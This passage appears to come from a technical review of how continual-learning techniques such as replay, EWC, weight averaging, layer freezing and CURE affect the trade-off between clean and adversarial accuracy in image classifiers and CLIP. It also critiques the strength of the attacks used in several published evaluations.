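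Researchers now use versions of continual learning methods to make CLIP robust to attacks. CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions that can classify images into categories it was never specifically trained on. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) penalizes CLIP when its features for an attacked image move away from those for the clean image or from those of the original model. The details of such penalties seem to matter. In preliminary experiments, *LORE* (2025) found that fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images greatly reduced its accuracy on clean ones, and that adding a simple penalty gave a poor trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

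Replay, the most direct remedy, keeps some old data and mixes it into the new training. Its main difficulty in continual learning is storage, which grows with the number of tasks, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out. McCaffary describes two ways around this. One trains a second network to generate imitation examples of the old tasks. The other, REMIND, stores compressed features, so the memory needed for 20,000 raw images can hold a million compressed ones.

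Adversarial training rarely has this difficulty, because the clean images are already available. Tsipras and colleagues trained on batches that were half clean images, which amounts to unlimited replay. This raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

Replay and EWC can also compensate for each other's weaknesses. In the materials-science experiments, networks trained with replay alone forgot noticeably when the stored examples covered too narrow a range, and adding EWC largely prevented this. Networks trained with both methods forgot less than those trained with EWC alone, even though their weights moved further, so how far the weights move is not a reliable measure of forgetting.

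### A slow copy of the weights

A network in training can also keep a second copy of itself that changes slowly. After each step, the program updates the copy by

$$\theta_{slow} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{slow} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

With α = 0.999, the copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the current weights at each step, so brief fluctuations mostly cancel out and lasting changes gradually appear in the copy.

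The idea has a parallel in neuroscience. According to complementary learning systems theory, as summarised in *Episodic looking* (2026), the brain has two kinds of memory because one alone can't both adapt quickly and build up stable general knowledge. The hippocampus quickly records individual experiences, and the neocortex gradually extracts regularities from them. In the artificial version, the network being trained is the fast learner and the averaged copy is the slow one. The parallel is loose, since the copy isn't trained on data and only averages the other network's weights. *Continual Learning, Fast and Slow* (2022) follows the theory more closely by also training the slow system, which learns general features for the fast one to use.

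Designs differ in how many copies they keep and how they use them. *TriRE* (2023) keeps one averaged copy, while CLS-ER, an earlier method it is compared with, keeps two that change at different speeds. *Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting* (2025) also keeps a faster and a slower copy. When its working model revisits a stored example, training pulls the model's prediction towards that of whichever copy was more accurate on that example. This combines averaging, replay and output matching. CURE, by Gowda and colleagues, uses a single slow copy and feeds its knowledge back into the working network in a step called "revision".

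A moving-average copy of the weights doesn't keep clean knowledge indefinitely. With batches of 128 images, one pass through CIFAR-10 takes 391 steps. If the copy starts from clean-trained weights and the decay rate α is 0.999, those weights make up 68% of the average after one pass and only 2% after ten. Adversarial training often lasts 100 passes or more, so by the end the copy is an average of recent adversarially trained networks and retains almost nothing of the clean-trained weights. It may still help by smoothing out noise or reducing robust overfitting.

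The benefit of averaging alone looks small. Wang and Ding (2025), in *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training*, list published results for a large CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES. Averaging the weights raised clean accuracy from 84.65% to 84.78% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.00% to 53.76%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 1.21 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.29. Because averaging needs no mask, a selective method that also uses a slow copy should have to beat these figures before anyone attributes its gains to the mask.

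### Changing the direction of the step

Gradient projection computes gradients for both the old and new tasks, then removes the part of the new gradient that lies along the old one. To a first approximation, the resulting update leaves the old-task loss unchanged.

In the two-weight example, suppose training has moved both weights from 0 to 0.1. The old-task gradient is (10, 0.1) and the new-task gradient is (−0.9, −0.9), so an ordinary step on the new task would raise both weights equally. After projection, the new gradient is about (0.01, −0.89), so the important weight hardly moves and the unimportant one moves almost as much as before. The method needs no importance scores, but it does need old data at each step. It also doesn't protect the old task at the starting point, where both weights are 0 and the old-task gradient is zero.

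Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, apply a related idea to clean and adversarial losses. Their method, CA-AT, computes a clean gradient g_c and an adversarial gradient g_a for each batch, and measures their agreement by the cosine of the angle between them, φ. A value of 1 means that they point the same way, and −1 means that they are opposed. If φ is no higher than a chosen threshold γ, the update uses

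$$g_* = g_a + \frac{\lVert g_a\rVert\left(\gamma\sqrt{1-\varphi^2} - \varphi\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\right)}{\lVert g_c\rVert\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\; g_c$$

The formula adds just enough of the clean gradient to raise the cosine between the final step and the clean gradient to γ. The amount depends on φ, the cosine between the two original gradients. With γ = 0.8 and gradients of equal length, the formula adds 0.65 times the clean gradient when φ is 0.5, 1.33 times when φ is 0, and 1.65 times when φ is −0.5. If φ is above γ, the step uses the clean gradient alone. Every weight can change, and the networks in the main experiments start from random weights, so the method balances two goals rather than protecting earlier learning.

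On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Xue and colleagues report 86.59% clean accuracy, compared with 82.39% for a baseline that gave the two losses equal weight. Accuracy under PGD was 74.42%, compared with 47.03% for the baseline. Gains of 27 points in robustness and four in clean accuracy would make most selective methods unnecessary.

This result does not hold under a stronger attack. In the appendix to an earlier version of the paper, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) report only 35.17% accuracy for the same network under AutoAttack. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 increased clean accuracy to 90.09% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 24.72%. Wang and Ding used ordinary PGD training on a network of nearly the same design and reached 85.29% clean accuracy and 47.70% under AutoAttack. Compared with that network, CA-AT with γ = 0.8 is about one point better on clean images and more than twelve points worse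 under attack. Other training settings may explain part of the difference, but changing the balance in TRADES would gain one point of clean accuracy with a much smaller loss of robustness.

There were other signs that the PGD test was weak. Raising the attack limit from 8/255 to 32/255, which lets the attacker change each pixel four times as much, lowered CA-AT's PGD accuracy only from 74.42% to 70.33%. Xue and colleagues also tried an attack that uses no gradients, to check that CA-AT wasn't merely obscuring the gradients an attacker needs. CA-AT kept 73.44% accuracy under this attack, but an undefended network kept 70.30%, so the attack was unlikely to expose the problem.

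### Tests that treat clean data as the old task

The natural experiment is to compute Fisher scores on clean data, add the EWC penalty and then train on attacked data. In *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness*, elShehaby, Kotha and Matrawy (2024) did something close to this with a spam filter. They first trained the filter on ordinary emails, then retrained it in three sessions that included emails in which an attack had replaced words with near-synonyms.

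Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the original training emails from 99.55% to as low as 97.81%, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC) kept it almost constant. Accuracy on attacked emails started at 69.70% and rose to 96.36% with plain fine-tuning, but only to 88.0% with EWC. EWC therefore prevented a loss of less than two points on clean emails, but its accuracy on attacked emails was about eight points lower than with plain fine-tuning.

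elShehaby and colleagues regard the difference on attacked emails as insignificant because the confidence intervals mostly overlap. Their own figures suggest otherwise: over five runs, the standard deviations in the last session were 1.3 and 1.2 points, far smaller than the gap. The study is also a limited guide to image classifiers. It measured clean accuracy on training emails instead of new ones, and it retrained on collected attacks instead of computing fresh ones at each step. It didn't compare several penalty strengths either, so EWC may have done no more than choose a different point on the same trade-off.

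Wang and Ding tested EWC on CIFAR-10 with full adversarial training, but with a different old task. Since the attacks change as the network changes, they treated every 20 passes through the data as a new task and used EWC to protect what the network had learned from earlier attacks. They first checked whether the network forgot earlier attacks by collecting attacked images that it classified correctly at each of five stages of training. The finished network got about 10% of them wrong.

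They then added several continual-learning methods to PGD training and to TRADES. They evaluated each network at the point in training where its robust accuracy was highest, so the baselines benefited from early stopping. Their own method, AMS, matches the outputs of several earlier copies of the network and gives more influence to copies that assign a high probability to the correct class.

| Added protection | PGD training: clean | PGD training: AutoAttack | TRADES: clean | TRADES: AutoAttack |
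|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 47.70% | 83.25% | 49.11% |
| Replay of earlier attacked images | 82.72% | 47.81% | 80.86% | 49.82% |
| EWC | 83.21% | 49.53% | 83.75% | 50.37% |
| Output matching | 83.84% | 50.45% | 84.32% | 50.68% |
| AMS | 84.45% | 51.63% | 84.86% | 51.22% |

With PGD training, each method in the table made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images, as one would expect when the protected knowledge is itself about resisting attacks. EWC gained 1.8 points of robust accuracy and lost 2.1 points of clean accuracy, much like the ordinary trade-off between the two. GCR, another form of replay that was tested, lowered both. With TRADES, EWC and both forms of output matching improved both accuracies, perhaps because the TRADES loss trains on clean images throughout, so the earlier networks had useful clean knowledge to preserve. Matching outputs also beat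 penalising weight changes on all four measures, which is slight evidence against the idea that knowledge is best protected in individual weights.

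## Experiments that freeze some layers and retrain the others

Freezing whole layers is the simplest kind of update mask. A network has few enough layers that researchers can try most choices of which to freeze, so these experiments test fairly directly which parts must change for a network to become robust. Their results conflict. For example, two studies that used ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 reached opposite conclusions about its first layers.

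In an image classifier, layers near the input respond to edges and textures, and layers near the output respond to whole objects. Retraining the early layers might be enough if attacks mainly exploit fine texture, while retraining the late layers might be enough if attacks mainly exploit badly placed boundaries between classes.

### Retraining from the front or from the back

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided VGG and ResNet networks into six modules, from the first layer to the final classification layer. They took a network trained on clean images, reset some modules to random values and retrained them on attacked images while keeping the rest frozen. They also started with an adversarially trained network and retrained part of it on clean images. In most runs, they retrained either all the modules before a chosen point or all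 the modules after it.

In experiments in both directions on CIFAR-10, with an attack limit of 8/255, a network was robust only if its early layers had most recently been trained on attacked images. Retraining only the late layers on attacked images did not make the network robust. When Siddiqui and Breuel reset the first two modules of a robust network and retrained them on clean images, the network lost its robustness, but its clean accuracy hardly changed.

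They then moved the cut through ResNet-18 one layer at a time. The first layer brought the largest single gain in robust accuracy, and the gains levelled off after about seven layers. They also tried every combination of modules and found that the early ones were still essential.

Retraining the late layers probably fails because of how attacks change the networks' internal signals. In a clean-trained ResNet-50, attacked and clean images already produced noticeably different signals after the first block, and by the fourth block the signals hardly overlapped. The late layers therefore have to classify signals that clean images almost never produce. They can't memorise these signals, because the attacker computes a new attack whenever the late layers change.

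The early layers mattered less on larger images. On ImageNet, the middle modules of ResNet-50 were also important for robustness, perhaps because most of the network's weights come after the first modules. Siddiqui and Breuel trained on ImageNet with a single-step attack that needs less computation and a perturbation limit of 4/255, so image size was not the only difference.

It is hard to tell from these experiments how much clean accuracy the frozen layers preserved, because half of each batch in the adversarial runs on CIFAR-10 consisted of clean images. Tsipras and colleagues had already raised clean accuracy by mixing batches this way while training all the weights.

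### A study that favours the middle blocks

Gowda and colleagues ran a similar experiment before designing CURE, their method for choosing individual weights to update at each training step. They trained ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, reset one or more of the network's four blocks, and retrained those blocks on adversarial images with everything else frozen.

Updating only the first block lowered both clean and robust accuracy, and updating later blocks lowered accuracy less. Updating the second and third blocks while freezing the first and last gave the best balance. Gowda and colleagues report that this improved both accuracies compared with full-parameter adversarial training and kept robust accuracy fairly stable over a long run. Updating the first two blocks also reduced robust overfitting, but with lower accuracy, while updating the last two led to overfitting.

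Siddiqui and Breuel's results suggest changing the early layers, while Gowda and colleagues' results suggest leaving the first block unchanged. Resetting does not explain the disagreement, because both groups reset the layers they retrained. Gowda and colleagues also found the same overall pattern when they repeated their study without resetting, though accuracy was slightly higher in some settings.

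Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Gowda and colleagues say that updating the first block reduces robustness. They must mean compared with full-parameter adversarial training, because a clean-trained network has almost no robust accuracy to lose. Siddiqui and Breuel were mainly asking whether a network becomes much more robust than an undefended one. Suppose robust accuracy is 0% for an undefended network, 30% for one with a retrained first block, and 50% for a fully retrained one. Retraining only the first block then gains 30 points over Siddiqui and Breuel's baseline but falls 20 points short of Gowda and colleagues' baseline.

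The baseline also affects how good the results for the middle blocks look. In Gowda and colleagues' experiments, full-parameter adversarial training from random weights reached 82.78% clean accuracy and 51.30% accuracy under PGD-20. Starting from clean-trained weights, it reached 84.37% clean accuracy and 43.92% under PGD-20. A partly frozen network with 85% clean accuracy and 47% robust accuracy would beat the second baseline on both measures but be less robust than the first. Comparing against the second baseline isolates the effect of freezing, but someone who just wants a good robust network would compare the partly frozen network with the first.

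The findings still conflict. If robustness requires retraining the earliest layers, a network whose first block is frozen at its clean-trained values should do badly, but Gowda and colleagues found that it did well. Siddiqui and Breuel trained for 300 passes through the data, so their late-layer runs may have overfitted, as Gowda and colleagues' last two blocks did. Siddiqui and Breuel also included clean images in their batches, which may have reduced robustness. The batch normalisation layers could also matter, since Gowda and colleagues found that CURE updated them more than the convolutional layers. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations.

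### Starting from a robust network

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, treated robustness as the ability to preserve and clean accuracy as the new task to learn. They divided Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network into 17 blocks, reset the last few and retrained only those on clean images. They repeated the experiment, resetting and retraining more blocks each time.

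When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last block or two, robustness held and even rose slightly, but it suddenly collapsed as they unfroze more blocks. This agrees with Siddiqui and Breuel that late layers can train on clean images without losing robustness, provided that the layers feeding them remain robust.

When the new task uses different images, preserving robustness by freezing layers greatly reduces clean accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues took a robust CIFAR-100 network, froze everything except its last layer and retrained that layer for CIFAR-10. The result had 72.05% clean accuracy and 17.70% robust accuracy. The same procedure with an ordinary CIFAR-100 network gave 83.05% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

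They then unfroze all the weights and used a form of output matching, the approach from *Learning without Forgetting*. Their loss was

$$L(x,y) + \lambda\,\lVert z_\theta(x) - z_{robust}(x)\rVert_2$$

where z is the list of numbers that reaches the final classification layer. The second term penalises the new network when its internal description of a clean image differs from the robust network's description. During the first half of training only the final layer could change, and after that the other weights could change too.

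| Transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network, all but the last layer frozen | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| Output matching, λ = 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Output matching, λ = 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| Output matching, λ = 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| Output matching, λ = 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |

With λ = 0.005, output matching gained more than seven points of clean accuracy over freezing at nearly the same robustness. The comparison is imperfect because only the frozen network was trained with image augmentation. Still, a network could clearly retain what it had learned without keeping its weights fixed. With very small values of λ, the network lost almost all of its robustness.

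The method also worked when the old and new tasks used the same images. Continuing to train the robust CIFAR-10 network on clean images with λ = 0.0001 raised its clean accuracy from 87.25% to 87.81% and its PGD-20 accuracy from 45.84% to 46.54%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 59.87% to 61.38% and PGD-20 accuracy from 22.76% to 23.95%. The gains are small, but they show that some of the lost clean accuracy could be recovered without reducing robustness, at least against PGD.

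Shafahi and colleagues also found that training late layers can make an attack less effective without making the network robust, which could mislead any experiment on those layers. They froze an ordinary, non-robust ImageNet network and trained extra layers on top of it using clean CIFAR-100 images. With five extra hidden layers, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.00% to 6.61%. They suspected that overconfidence had flattened the loss PGD relies on. When they used an attack that avoids this problem, accuracy fell back to 0.00%.

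### More trainable layers in a traffic-sign classifier

Neddo, Willis and colleagues (2025), in *Poster*, proposed protecting image classifiers with LoRA. A longer version of the work calls the resulting add-ons Elytras and compares them with ordinary fine-tuning that freezes different numbers of layers. The network was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them together. It had already learned to classify clean pictures of traffic signs, and Neddo and colleagues fine-tuned it on attacked ones without resetting any layers.

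The network did better on attacked images when fewer of its parameters were frozen. With one layer frozen, it performed about as well as an Elytra. With three layers frozen, its clean accuracy was about the same as an Elytra's, but the Elytra had 99.7% fewer trainable parameters.

This is only weak evidence that freezing reduces robustness, because Neddo and colleagues prepared the attacked images in advance instead of computing new attacks as the network changed. Before any hardening, the network classified 73.65% of the AutoAttack images correctly, whereas a fresh attack with the same limit of 8/255 would normally bring an undefended network's accuracy close to zero. After an Elytra trained on such images, accuracy on them rose to 97.92% and clean accuracy rose from 97.74% to 98.99%, so the attacked images seem to have worked partly as extra training data.

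In an earlier experiment on stop signs alone, the hardened network recognised 99.9% of attacked signs but only 79.9% of clean ones. It may have learned to treat the attack's noise as a feature of stop signs. The freezing result therefore suggests that more trainable layers help a network learn a known set of altered images, which is much easier than resisting an attacker who adapts.

### What CLIP loses when its whole image encoder changes

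CLIP can lose more abilities through fine-tuning than a CIFAR-10 classifier can, because it can recognise categories that the fine-tuning images don't include. It has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, each of which produces a list of numbers called an embedding. To classify a photograph, it compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and chooses the phrase with the highest cosine similarity.

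Two methods for making CLIP robust serve as the usual baselines, and both can change every weight in the image encoder, starting from CLIP's trained values. TeCoA, by Mao and colleagues, attacks ImageNet photographs and trains the encoder to match each one to the phrase for its correct class. FARE, introduced by Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, uses no labels. Its loss is

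$$\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert \phi(z) - \phi_{org}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

The attack searches for the altered image z whose embedding is furthest from the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image x. Training then reduces the distance between the two embeddings. This is output matching in which the undefended original encoder receives only clean images.

Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that keeping the embeddings close keeps CLIP's classification scores close. For any phrase t, the change in cosine similarity is at most

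$$\frac{2\,\lVert \phi_{new}(x) - \phi_{org}(x)\rVert_2}{\max\big(\lVert \phi_{org}(x)\rVert_2,\ \lVert \phi_{new}(x)\rVert_2\big)}$$

If an embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, any phrase's score can change by at most 0.1. This bound also covers phrases that never appeared in training, whereas TeCoA's loss uses only ImageNet class names.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained CLIP with TeCoA and with FARE for two passes over ImageNet, using a perturbation limit of 4/255, and tested the resulting models on 13 other datasets. CLIP's average clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 54.2% with TeCoA and to 61.1% with FARE. Under attacks with the same limit, robust accuracy was 31.9% with TeCoA and 32.4% with FARE. FARE therefore kept about seven more points of clean accuracy at similar robustness, without freezing any of the image encoder.

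Much of TeCoA's loss in clean accuracy looks like real forgetting. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet, the dataset it trained on, was 75.2%, slightly above the original CLIP's 74.9%. On a dataset of car models, it fell from 77.9% to 37.9%. The ImageNet labels probably hid some of the accuracy lost in making the model robust, but training clearly overwrote some of what CLIP had learned. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* addresses this by replacing ImageNet with a million captioned images from the web, so that training no longer ties many different pictures to a single phrase.

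### Swapping layers between two versions of CLIP

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, looked for the layers responsible for these gains and losses. They started with the original CLIP and progressively replaced its layers with FARE's, one component at a time from the input onward, without further training.

On Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, the original CLIP had 0% accuracy under attack. Replacing only the embedding layer, which turns patches of the image into numbers, raised this to 55.0%. Also replacing the first attention layer, which mixes information between patches, raised it to 80.7%. Replacing the remaining layers added little.

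Compared with the original CLIP's embedding layer, FARE's responded more strongly to broad shapes and less to fine detail, where much of the attack's noise lies. FARE's first attention layer gave almost the same output whatever the image was. Its outputs for a plain white image and for ordinary photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP.

The effect on clean accuracy depended on the test images. On ImageNet, which was used to train FARE, clean accuracy fell and robustness rose as the early layers changed. On Flowers102, a flower dataset not used to train FARE, clean and robust accuracy both kept falling as Nie and colleagues replaced more of the deeper layers.

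This suggests that the two explanations for lost clean accuracy may apply to different parts of the network. Changing the early layers removes fine patterns that help with clean images but are easy to attack, so some of that loss may be unavoidable. Changing the deeper layers seems to damage knowledge about other kinds of images while adding little robustness, and freezing them could prevent that. This distinction would also help reconcile these results with those of Gowda and colleagues, who tested only on the dataset they used for training. They could detect the accuracy lost by changing early layers, but not the forgetting of other datasets.

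### R-Adapt, step by step

Nie and colleagues used these findings to build R-Adapt, a defence that freezes every weight in CLIP and imitates the two changes they had found near the input.

The image first passes through a mild blur. R-Adapt separates it into patterns of different fineness and multiplies each pattern's strength by

$$\exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2D_0^2}\right)$$

where D is roughly the number of times the pattern repeats across the image, and D₀ is usually 40. A pattern with 10 repeats keeps 97% of its strength, one with 40 keeps 61%, and one with 80 keeps only 14%.

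R-Adapt then changes the output h of the first attention layer to

$$\hat h = \alpha A + \beta h$$

A is a fixed block of numbers, called the anchor, which is the same for every image. The variants of R-Adapt differ in where they get A:

- The training-free variant feeds a plain white image to the original CLIP and records the first attention layer's output. It uses α = 1.2 and β = −0.8, so it also subtracts most of the layer's normal response.
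- The model-guided variant records the same output from a robust model such as TeCoA or FARE. With α = 1.2 and β = 0, it replaces the attention layer's output entirely.
- R-Adapt+ starts with the white-image anchor and trains it on attacked versions of 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The anchor is the only thing that training changes.

Even when β is 0, the blurred image still reaches the deeper layers, because a transformer adds each attention layer's output to that layer's input.

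Nie and colleagues retrained TeCoA and FARE for comparison and tested all the methods on 16 datasets. The table shows average accuracy on clean images and under two attacks with a limit of 4/255. APGD is one of the improved versions of PGD in AutoAttack.

| Method | Clean | APGD | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.2% | 48.4% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 52.8% | 53.7% |
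| R-Adapt, anchor from CLIP | 66.2% | 48.4% | 39.2% |
| R-Adapt, anchor from TeCoA | 65.5% | 53.8% | 49.3% |
| R-Adapt, anchor from FARE | 64.5% | 55.6% | 53.8% |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0% | 57.2% | 53.5% |

R-Adapt+ was 10.8 points more accurate than FARE on clean data and about as robust to PGD attacks. It lost only 2.8 points of clean accuracy compared with the original CLIP, though the loss varied between datasets. On photographs of food, clean accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%.

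The clean results are good evidence that freezing CLIP's weights protects its broader abilities, but the robustness results are much less convincing. Plain PGD beat the supposedly stronger APGD against every version of R-Adapt in the table, by more than nine points for the training-free version. The averages that Nie and colleagues label AutoAttack are identical to those for APGD alone, so they don't reflect the full set of four attacks.

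The baselines also look too robust. In Nie and colleagues' tests, the attack lowered FARE's accuracy by only 3.4 points, from 56.2% to 52.8%. With the same training limit, Schlarmann and colleagues found a drop of 28.7 points, from 61.1% to 32.4%, using two 100-step attacks from the AutoAttack family. A weaker attack in Nie and colleagues' tests could explain such a large difference. The choice of datasets probably doesn't, because the two groups' datasets overlap heavily.

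The blur is another reason for doubt. On Caltech256, adding only the blur to the original CLIP raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 57.5%. Adding only the anchor raised it to 44.2%, and using both raised it to 82.5%. But an attacker can treat a fixed blur as the network's first layer, compute gradients through it and put the changes into coarser patterns that the blur lets through. An otherwise undefended network would probably still be fairly easy to fool this way.

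If the attacks were too weak, the result of the layer-swapping experiment is also less certain, because it used the same kind of attack. The early layers might stop only the easiest attacks, and deeper layers might contribute more against strong ones. Siddiqui and Breuel's separate evidence makes it likely that the early layers matter, but not that changing them alone is enough for a model like CLIP.

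### Does a layer that can stay frozen store clean knowledge?

If freezing a layer does no harm in these experiments, the other layers can learn the task without changes to that layer. This could be true for several reasons, so it doesn't show that the frozen layer is where the network stores its knowledge of clean data.

A tiny network with two weights multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, so its output is six times its input. If a new task requires an output of twelve times the input, training can freeze the first weight and raise the second to 6, or freeze the second and raise the first to 4. Either choice works for the new task, but both destroy the old ability to multiply by six, which depended on the two weights together.

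A frozen layer may be useful without containing any learned knowledge. Gowda and colleagues cite earlier work by Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, who froze nearly all of a network at its random starting values and trained only the scale and shift parameters of its batch normalisation. The network still became remarkably accurate, although its frozen weights had never been trained.

Resetting causes a similar problem for the layers that do change, because it erases whatever they had learned. If clean accuracy recovers after retraining, a layer may have stored nothing important, or it may have relearned what was erased. In Siddiqui and Breuel's reverse experiment, clean accuracy hardly changed after they reset and retrained the first two modules of a robust network. But those modules still had to process every image, so they may have relearned something important.

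Resetting a layer *without* retraining is more informative because it measures how much the finished network depends on that layer's particular weights. Siddiqui and Breuel also tried this on ResNet-50. The adversarially trained network was very sensitive to resetting its early layers, and the clean-trained network was less so. This supports their view that adversarial training puts something important in the early layers, but it doesn't show where the network stores the information it uses to classify clean data.

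Nie and colleagues' layer swaps give the best evidence about clean knowledge. Accuracy on flowers more likely fell because fine-tuning had damaged what the deeper layers had learned about flowers than because FARE's layers didn't fit with CLIP's. That mismatch disappears once all the layers come from FARE, yet accuracy was still falling as the swap approached that point.

A more direct test could run the same adversarial training twice, freezing a chosen layer at its clean-trained values in one run and at random values in the other. If the first run ends with higher clean accuracy at equal robustness, the layer's clean-trained weights help preserve that accuracy. If the two runs end up the same, the benefit of freezing comes from training fewer weights.

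## CURE: choosing at every step which weights to update

Freezing a whole block treats every weight in it alike, though some may matter far more than others for clean images. After their block-freezing study, Gowda and colleagues developed Conserve-Update-Revise (CURE), which ranks individual weights at every step of adversarial training and leaves the lowest-ranked ones out of that step's update. With CURE, a ResNet-18 reached 86.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than four points above the TRADES result they compare it with, and was slightly more robust. But CURE also trains the network to agree with a slowly averaged copy of itself, so the gain can't be credited to the selective updates alone.

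### The training procedure

The network first trains on clean images in the usual way, and adversarial training starts from the resulting weights. For each batch of images, the program then does the following:

1. It attacks the images with ten-step PGD under the usual limit of 8/255.
2. It computes a loss on the clean and attacked images.
3. It gives every weight a score.
4. With a probability of 20%, it updates the slow copy of the network.
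5. It adds a penalty to the loss if the network's answers differ from the slow copy's.
6. It computes the gradient of the total loss, sets the gradient to zero for the lowest-scoring weights and updates the network.

The loss in step 2 is

$$L_{adv} = L(x, y) + D_{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

where p is the network's list of class probabilities. This is the TRADES loss with the weight of the penalty set to 1.

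The score in step 3 is called Robust Gradient Prominence (RGP):

$$\mathrm{RGP}(w) = \alpha\left|\frac{\partial L(x,y)}{\partial w}\right| + (1-\alpha)\left|\frac{\partial L(x+\delta,y)}{\partial w}\right|$$

Each gradient measures how quickly the classification loss changes as a single weight changes, first on clean images and then on attacked ones. The setting α controls how much the clean images count.

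The mask removes the lowest p% of weights from the update. Gowda and colleagues used p = 30 and α = 0.1 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, p = 50 and α = 0.3 for WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network, and p = 20 and α = 0.2 for PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18. CURE therefore updates at least half of the weights at every step, whereas Wang and colleagues' mask leaves only about 5% trainable.

The slow copy follows the averaging rule from continual learning, except that most steps skip it:

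$$\theta_{rev} \leftarrow d\,\theta_{rev} + (1-d)\,\theta \quad \text{with probability } r$$

Here d is 0.999 and r is 0.2. The penalty in step 5 compares the two networks on both kinds of image:

$$L_{CR} = D_{KL}\big(p_{rev}(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big) + D_{KL}\big(p_{rev}(x+\delta)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

The total loss is L_adv + γL_CR, where γ is 1 for ResNet-18 and 0.5 for the WideResNet. Gowda and colleagues call this part of the method "revision".

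Because the copy changes at only one step in five, it keeps clean-trained weights much longer than an ordinary moving average would. With batches of 128 images, it is updated about 78 times in one pass through CIFAR-10. If the copy starts from the clean-trained weights, those weights still make up 92% of it after one pass, 46% after ten and 2% after fifty. Gowda and colleagues also lower r during training, which would make the clean-trained weights last even longer.

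So for much of a 200-pass run, the penalty pulls the network's outputs towards those of a copy that is still partly clean-trained. On clean images, this works much like output matching in *Learning without Forgetting*. On attacked images, the copy may be a poor target at first, since a clean-trained network has almost no robustness.

### Scoring four weights

The table shows the score for four invented weights with α = 0.1. For the first weight, the score is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The last column shows the squared clean gradient, a rough estimate of how strongly EWC would penalize changes to each weight.

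| Weight | Clean gradient | Gradient under attack | CURE's score | Clean gradient squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.0004 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.048 | 0.09 |

The mask freezes C if it freezes one weight in four, and both C and D if it freezes half. Weight A has by far the largest clean gradient and stays trainable in both cases, because its score is the second highest.

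EWC would do almost the opposite, constraining A most and leaving C practically free, on the grounds that changing C does no harm. CURE freezes low-scoring weights and updates important ones, so the word "conserve" is misleading if it suggests that the method freezes the weights that matter most for clean accuracy.

Gowda and colleagues argue for updating the weights that most influence predictions, and say that freezing the others prevents overwriting and leaves capacity for new learning. Freezing a low-scoring weight could indeed protect real knowledge, because after clean training even an essential weight has a clean gradient close to zero. In the earlier example with two weights, both had a gradient of exactly zero at the old solution, although one was a hundred times as important as the other.

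This protection would not last, though. Once an essential weight drifts from its old value, its clean gradient grows, its score rises and CURE starts updating it. Because the loss includes a term for clean images, these updates may well pull the weight back towards a value that works well on those images. In that case the clean loss preserves the knowledge, and the mask only allows the updates.

Averaging over a batch can also give important weights a low score, as it does in EWC, because opposite gradients from different images cancel out.

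A mask that removes the smallest gradients removes changes that would have been small anyway. If the gradients in a layer follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the score ranks weights roughly by gradient size, the 30% of weights with the smallest gradients would account for about 7% of the total distance that all the weights move in a plain gradient step, and the smallest 50% for about 20%. These figures are rough, because real gradients may be distributed differently and the score leaves out two of the penalties in the loss.

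It isn't entirely clear how the program sets the threshold. According to the description of the method, the mask selects weights within each layer, so the updated share would be the same in every layer (70% when p is 30). But Gowda and colleagues also present charts where this share varies between layers and between the start and end of training, with more updates in some middle and final layers. A fixed percentage in each layer can't produce that pattern, so perhaps the program applies one threshold to the whole network, or the charts show something other than the share of weights updated.

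### Do masked weights stay still?

Setting a weight's gradient to zero does not necessarily stop the weight from moving. CURE uses stochastic gradient descent with weight decay and with momentum, which carries part of each update over into later steps. The code that Gowda and colleagues released runs on the software library PyTorch. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *SGD*, the optimiser makes three calculations at each step:

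$$g \leftarrow g + \lambda\theta, \qquad b \leftarrow \mu b + g, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta b$$

Here g is the gradient, λ is the weight decay, μ is the momentum and b is a running total of past gradients. If the mask sets g to zero beforehand, the weight still moves because of the λθ term and whatever remains in b.

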